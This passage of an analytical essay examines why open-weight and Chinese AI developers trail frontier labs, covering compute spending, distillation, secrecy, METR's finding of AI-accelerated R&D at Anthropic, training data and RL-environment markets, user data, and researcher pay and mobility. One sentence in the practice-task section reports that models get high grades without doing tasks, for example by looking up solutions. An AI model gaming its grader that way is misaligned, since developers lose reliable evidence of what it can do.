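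Skipping experiments also explains a little of how later developers catch up. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's, but its spending on final training runs was only 15 times as large, because MiniMax put a bigger share of its money into them. At a sixfold rate, this reduces the predicted lag from 16 months to 12. For Z.ai, the same comparison reduces the lag by only about one month. The evidence is limited because it comes from three companies and MiniMax's share is uncertain.

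The leaders' released models may also have cost less than their budgets suggest. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would cost up to about $160 million. MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs in a year. If it had put all of that into one model, each of those Anthropic models would have cost at most five times as much, and the predicted lag would have been about seven months. But Anthropic also spent heavily on the research that made those smaller runs possible, so this comparison understates how much more it spent than MiniMax.

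The remaining explanations are ways the measurements could understate the lag. Open-weight models are about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that tuning to benchmarks hides part of their lag. Leaders also use new models internally before releasing them, for more than three months with Mythos Preview. If the lag on private tests is 8 to 10 months and leaders hold models back for 1 to 3 months longer than followers do, the true lag is 9 to 13 months. This overlaps with the 9 to 14 months the formula gives for ratios of 15 to 25 and rates of 6-fold to 16-fold.

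The formula therefore passes the test, but only because its inputs are so uncertain that it could fit almost any lag between four and 20 months. The shortest measured lags, of two or three months, need a further explanation. The most likely ones are tuning to benchmarks and distillation, which overlap because a developer can ask a leading model for answers to the kind of question that a benchmark contains.

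### Secrecy and withheld models

Leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, and they have tightened security. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because weights are large, such a limit makes theft slower and gives more time for someone to detect it. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need 18 days to copy the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3.

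Ideas are hard to protect because they can fit in a sentence. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted discussion of sensitive projects to staff with permission to know about them. This may stop some leaks, but it also keeps the company's researchers from learning from each other, and those who change employers still take what they know with them.

Withholding a model blocks distillation more effectively, because outsiders can't train on answers they can't obtain. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, other developers had to wait two months for a public model of the same class, though they could still learn from the announcement that such a model was possible. The developer also loses sales by withholding a model, and a long delay would give a follower time to build a similar one.

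### AI that helps to build the next model

AI-assisted research could lengthen a developer's lead, not just protect it, as Korinek and Vipra feared. There is a small sign of this in work on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which Codex contributors added code representing very high effort rose from about 2% in spring 2025 to 8% a year later.

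The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

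METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. But other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

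Whether the lag lengthens when the leader speeds up depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is eight points behind the leader on the ECI and both improve by 14 points a year, so the follower is about seven months behind. The leader then doubles its pace.

| Follower's pace | Gap after one year | How long ago the leader was there | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
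| Stays the same | 22 points | 9 months | 19 months |
| Doubles six months later | 15 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Doubles at once | 8 points | 3 months | 3 months |

If the follower never speeds up, its backward-looking lag, the usual measure, rises only from seven months to nine, but the time it needs to reach today's frontier nearly triples. The usual measure could therefore miss the start of a widening lead. If the follower gets equally good AI help six months later than the leader, the gap in points nearly doubles but the lag in months hardly changes.

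Followers can probably get some of this help, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to programmers everywhere and open-weight models are only months behind. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4-fold. This could mean others sped up less than Anthropic. But METR also suggests Anthropic's earlier progress may look too slow in its own data, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

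Compute may limit the leader as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then keep producing excellent ideas, but capabilities would stop rising until the company obtained more chips. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If compute becomes the constraint, the companies with the most chips will benefit most from automated research, and a follower that learned their methods might lack the chips to use them.

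Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of the company's algorithmic progress. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold details that could help rival developers move faster. If those details are as valuable as Anthropic thinks, the company knows things about training models that its followers have not yet worked out.

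## Whether data and talent are concentrated

Most training data are free or for sale. The main exception is records of how customers use a product, which a developer normally needs customers to get. People who have led very large training runs are also scarce. The richest companies can outbid everyone else for them but often fail to keep them. Anthropic could remove its training secrets from METR's report, but it can't stop the researchers who know them from working elsewhere.

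### Five kinds of training data

| Kind of data | Who can get it | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone | Free, apart from storage and filtering |
| Licensed archives | Anyone the owner will sell to | Thousands of dollars a book, or tens of millions a year for a large publisher |
| Expert-written examples | Anyone who can hire the experts | Around $100 an hour |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Anyone, unless a rival has paid for exclusive use | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a task |
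| Records of product use | Mostly the company that runs the product | Rarely for sale |

A newcomer can download plenty of ordinary text. In 2024 the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a filtered collection of about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But new text is becoming harder to collect. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, though developers still have the text they collected earlier.

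Archives cost more. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. A $25 million deal would equal 0.25% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, but more than a sixth of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in nine months. Small developers can therefore afford at most a few such archives.

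The largest known payment for training data was a legal settlement. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books, and the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026.

That sum is a poor guide to what a newcomer would pay for books. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was legal, and so was buying printed books and scanning them, but that Anthropic had acquired millions of books illegally. At $20 each, 482,000 printed books would cost less than $10 million. But dozens of other copyright cases are still in the courts, and other judges could disagree. If developers had to license books at $3,000 each, the same collection would cost $1.4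 billion, which would shut out most small companies.

Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers. Mercor, which recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them $85 an hour on average, so 100,000 hours would cost $8.5 million before Mercor's own fee. Buying a supplier doesn't seem to give a developer control of this market. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and several of Scale's other customers moved their work elsewhere. According to SemiAnalysis, rivals such as Surge were already gaining ground, and more than 35 companies now sell reinforcement learning environments.

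### The price of a practice task

A reinforcement learning environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, with the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A program usually grades each of the model's attempts.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

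At $1,000 each, 10,000 shared tasks would cost $10 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, or $24 million for the whole set. Exclusive rights would raise the price of the tasks to $40 million or $50 million. A small company can therefore buy the same kind of tasks the leaders use, but it probably can't afford exclusive rights to many of them.

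A task must also suit the model's ability. Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. If it succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts and makes *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. Developers may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A weaker model could still learn from that task, which may be one reason followers can buy old datasets and environments at the steep discounts Lambert described.

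Spending on reinforcement learning environments is small compared with computing bills. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives an investor's much lower estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year, with spending expected to grow three to five times into 2026. Even $1 billion would be only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter.

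Newcomers can get some reinforcement learning environments for free. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect's founders say they run a community hub for these environments and want to give start-ups the kind of infrastructure that only large developers have had.

Quality is harder to buy, partly because models find ways to get a high grade without doing the task, such as looking up the solution in later versions of a program. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Software companies know their own products best, and leading developers may also get better access to them, because a developer with few users has less to offer as a partner. Anthropic works with the biology software company Benchling, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe.

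### Whether users' data keep the leaders ahead

A developer with a popular product learns from its users where the model fails. When a programmer accepts, edits or rejects the model's suggestion, the developer gets a realistic task and a grade for the answer without paying an expert. If this data improves the model, it attracts more users, who produce more data. A newcomer with an equally good model but no customers would then fall behind.

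Cursor, which sells programming tools, said in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on users' responses to its suggestions. It reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version and that users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Because Cursor compared the model only with its predecessor, the result doesn't show how much worse a company with a tenth of the users would have done.

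Returns to data usually fall as the amount of data grows. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is proportional to 1/*D*^β, where *D* is the amount of data. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data halves that error. If the error is 8% with a million records, it falls to 4% with 10 million, 2% with 100 million and 1% with a billion. A leader with a billion records would be only one percentage point ahead of a follower with 100 million.

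This reply is weaker for rare problems. If one conversation in a million concerns a particular software fault, a leader with a billion conversations has about 1,000 examples, and a follower with 10 million has about ten. The leader might learn to fix a fault that the follower has hardly seen.

Web search offers some evidence, because Google has long had far more user data than its rivals. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) estimated that giving Microsoft access to Google's click data would have only a limited effect on market shares. This result may not apply to AI models, which learn differently from search engines. The obvious test would be to train the same model with and without user conversations, but no leading AI developer appears to have published one.

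Developers leave some of the most useful records out of training for privacy reasons. Since 2025 Anthropic has trained on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but its terms exclude business customers' data by default. Those customers bring in most of its revenue and use its models for much of the hardest work the models do. A developer can still learn from what they complain about and what they pay for. A newcomer can make up for some of the data it lacks by having a model generate examples and another program check them, but this synthetic data is less useful for showing what customers will want next.

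DeepSeek's R1 reached o1-preview's level in 4.3 months, before DeepSeek's chatbot had a large audience, so user data clearly weren't necessary then. They may matter more for today's agents, which do long tasks inside companies. The study of 17 benchmarks gives closed developers' business customers as one possible reason for their greater lead on ordinary work.

Developers can also get user data by buying the company that holds it. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, recently acquired Cursor, a company valued at $60 billion, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战* (2026). That is about the price of three leading-edge fabs, so very few newcomers could get data this way.

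A foundry's production data are more exclusive than an AI developer's usage data. TSMC's records of which settings cause defects stay inside the company, and a wafer normally goes through only one foundry's process. A programmer can use Claude and OpenAI's Codex on the same day, giving both developers examples of similar work. A foundry also can't perfect a process without its own production data, whereas DeepSeek built a strong model before it had many users.

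### Where researchers train and work

China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers, and many of them have worked in the United States. Among leading researchers at a major AI conference in 2022, the think tank MacroPolo found that 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

Few of DeepSeek's early researchers have strong American ties. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on the company's first five papers. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, but 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

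DeepSeek's authors weren't beginners. Their median author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author of OpenAI's o1 report.

In June 2026, the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 with American experience were the most cited group, so foreign training still seemed to matter.

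The study took its career histories from a catalogue of research papers, which probably contains mistakes. It placed some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, which suggests it sometimes confused people with the same name. Such errors would make the share trained only in China look too low, while researchers who studied abroad without publishing would make it look too high. But the main finding is probably sound, and it means restricting visas or American jobs would not remove China's supply of capable researchers.

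Far fewer people have experience with large training runs than have a good degree. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes a Chinese recruiter who thought that only about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pretraining. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports another recruiter's estimate that about a dozen Chinese companies could keep paying for such training. Both numbers are guesses by recruiters, who profit when talent is scarce, but a dozen is far more than the three companies at the leading edge of chipmaking.

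### What companies pay for researchers

In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making offers, but Meta denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

Offers like this make more sense for a company with a large computing bill. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute costs almost $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A researcher's idea that cut that by 1% would save nearly $400 million a year. At Z.ai's rate of spending in early 2025, the same idea would have saved less than $4 million. The company with the most chips can therefore afford to pay the most for people who use them well, which tends to concentrate talent where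 compute is already concentrated.

Chinese pay is lower but rising fast. 智能涌现 reports that an ordinary researcher at a large company can earn 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $300,000 to $400,000), and a few leaders earn more than 100 million yuan. Some doctoral interns get more than 5,000 yuan a day.

Staff are still a fairly small part of developers' total costs. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 a month for each one, according to Kabir (2026), *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. The table compares that with the company's total operating costs and with Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese developers. Anthropic's operating costs are calculated from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

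| Company | Period | Staff costs | Total costs | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Q3 2026 | $1.7 billion | $17.6 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $314 million | 15% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $72 million | $312 million | 23% |

All employees are included, not only researchers. The smaller companies' higher shares mainly reflect how little they spent on serving customers.

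The accounts leave out much of what employees gain from their shares. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, its 5,300 employees held stock worth about $232 billion, or $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The seven founders hold about $139 billion. If the total includes their shares, the other employees hold about $17 million each on average, which is still a strong reason to join a successful developer early. A start-up can offer shares too, but its recruits have to believe that it will succeed.

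High pay doesn't always keep researchers. Kabir reports that one researcher left Meta a year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. According to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists over one year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and their median tenure was only 0.8 years. The short tenure mostly reflects hiring, because if a group grows from 100 people to 250 in a year, at least 60% of them must have joined during that year.

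### Researchers who leave

California makes it easy for researchers to change jobs. Since the 19th century, state law has voided most non-compete agreements, which forbid employees from joining a rival. A company can sue a former employee who takes its files, but that employee will usually still remember which experiments failed.

Michigan began to enforce non-compete agreements in 1985, and Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often, compared with inventors in states that didn't enforce them. Taiwan allows these agreements, and TSMC relied partly on one when it sued a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel in 2025.

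Former employees have also founded some of the leaders' strongest competitors. People who left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by November 2026 the two companies' models held the top two places on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's employees could finance more start-ups by selling their shares. They are allowed to sell up to 10% on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

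But people also move from start-ups to the leading labs. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, lost four co-founders in a year. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that one of them, Lilian Weng, left on July 27, 2026, and that news of her move to OpenAI came two days later. Anthropic has hired John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development at Google, and the economist Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the main case for concentration. Universities lose people too, and *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI.

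Methods spread between AI companies as researchers move from one to another. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, ChinaTechNews reports. 智能涌现 describes a researcher who worked on Z.ai's GLM-4.5, then joined Moonshot and helped train Kimi K3 to write programs, a strength of Z.ai's models. Some candidates also reveal their employers' methods in job interviews, so a company can learn something even from people it doesn't hire.

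智能涌现 compares this with the chip industry of the 1950s and 1960s, when a few dozen engineers held a company's most valuable knowledge. A leading-edge fab now depends on thousands of specialists and on machines tuned to work together, so hiring one person transfers much less knowledge. As training systems become more complicated, the same could happen in AI, but individual researchers still seem able to take useful methods from one developer to the next.

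### One rich entrant and one poor one

Elon Musk's xAI had far more money than most newcomers, and in early 2025 its Grok 3 briefly had the highest score in MIRI's data. xAI's owner, SpaceX, now has the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2. But neither of the top two models on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 came from xAI. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Musk said in March 2026 that xAI had not been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it. xAI co-founder Ross Nordeen has since joined Anthropic.

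A shortage of chips may explain part of xAI's decline, since at the end of 2025 it used only about half as much compute as Anthropic. But Anthropic used far less compute than OpenAI, by Epoch AI's estimates, and still reached the top. Money and chips evidently weren't enough for xAI, and losing experienced people probably hurt it.

Z.ai came close to the frontier while spending much less. In the first half of 2025 it had only $27 million in revenue and spent $183 million on R&D compute, which would pay for less than five days of Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind the frontier in 2026. Z.ai's budget had probably grown by then, because it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in January. It also had an experienced team that came out of Tsinghua University, and it could use methods and data that others had already paid to develop.

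For a company that wants to stay about six months behind, the scarcest input is probably a team that has trained large models before. The company can rent chips for a 10²⁶ run for about $160 million and buy useful practice tasks for perhaps $10 million, but a poor team could waste both. A company that wants to lead needs far more compute, because it has to find new methods instead of learning which ones worked elsewhere. Peter Gostev of Arena AI, quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), thinks capability breakthroughs probably come from using more compute. Kaplan gives more credit to algorithms, but testing those also takes huge numbers of chips.

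The shortage of people is partly a result of the shortage of chips. Researchers can only learn to manage a run on tens of thousands of chips at a company that has them. A new company can hire some of these researchers, but many will want to know how much compute they would have.
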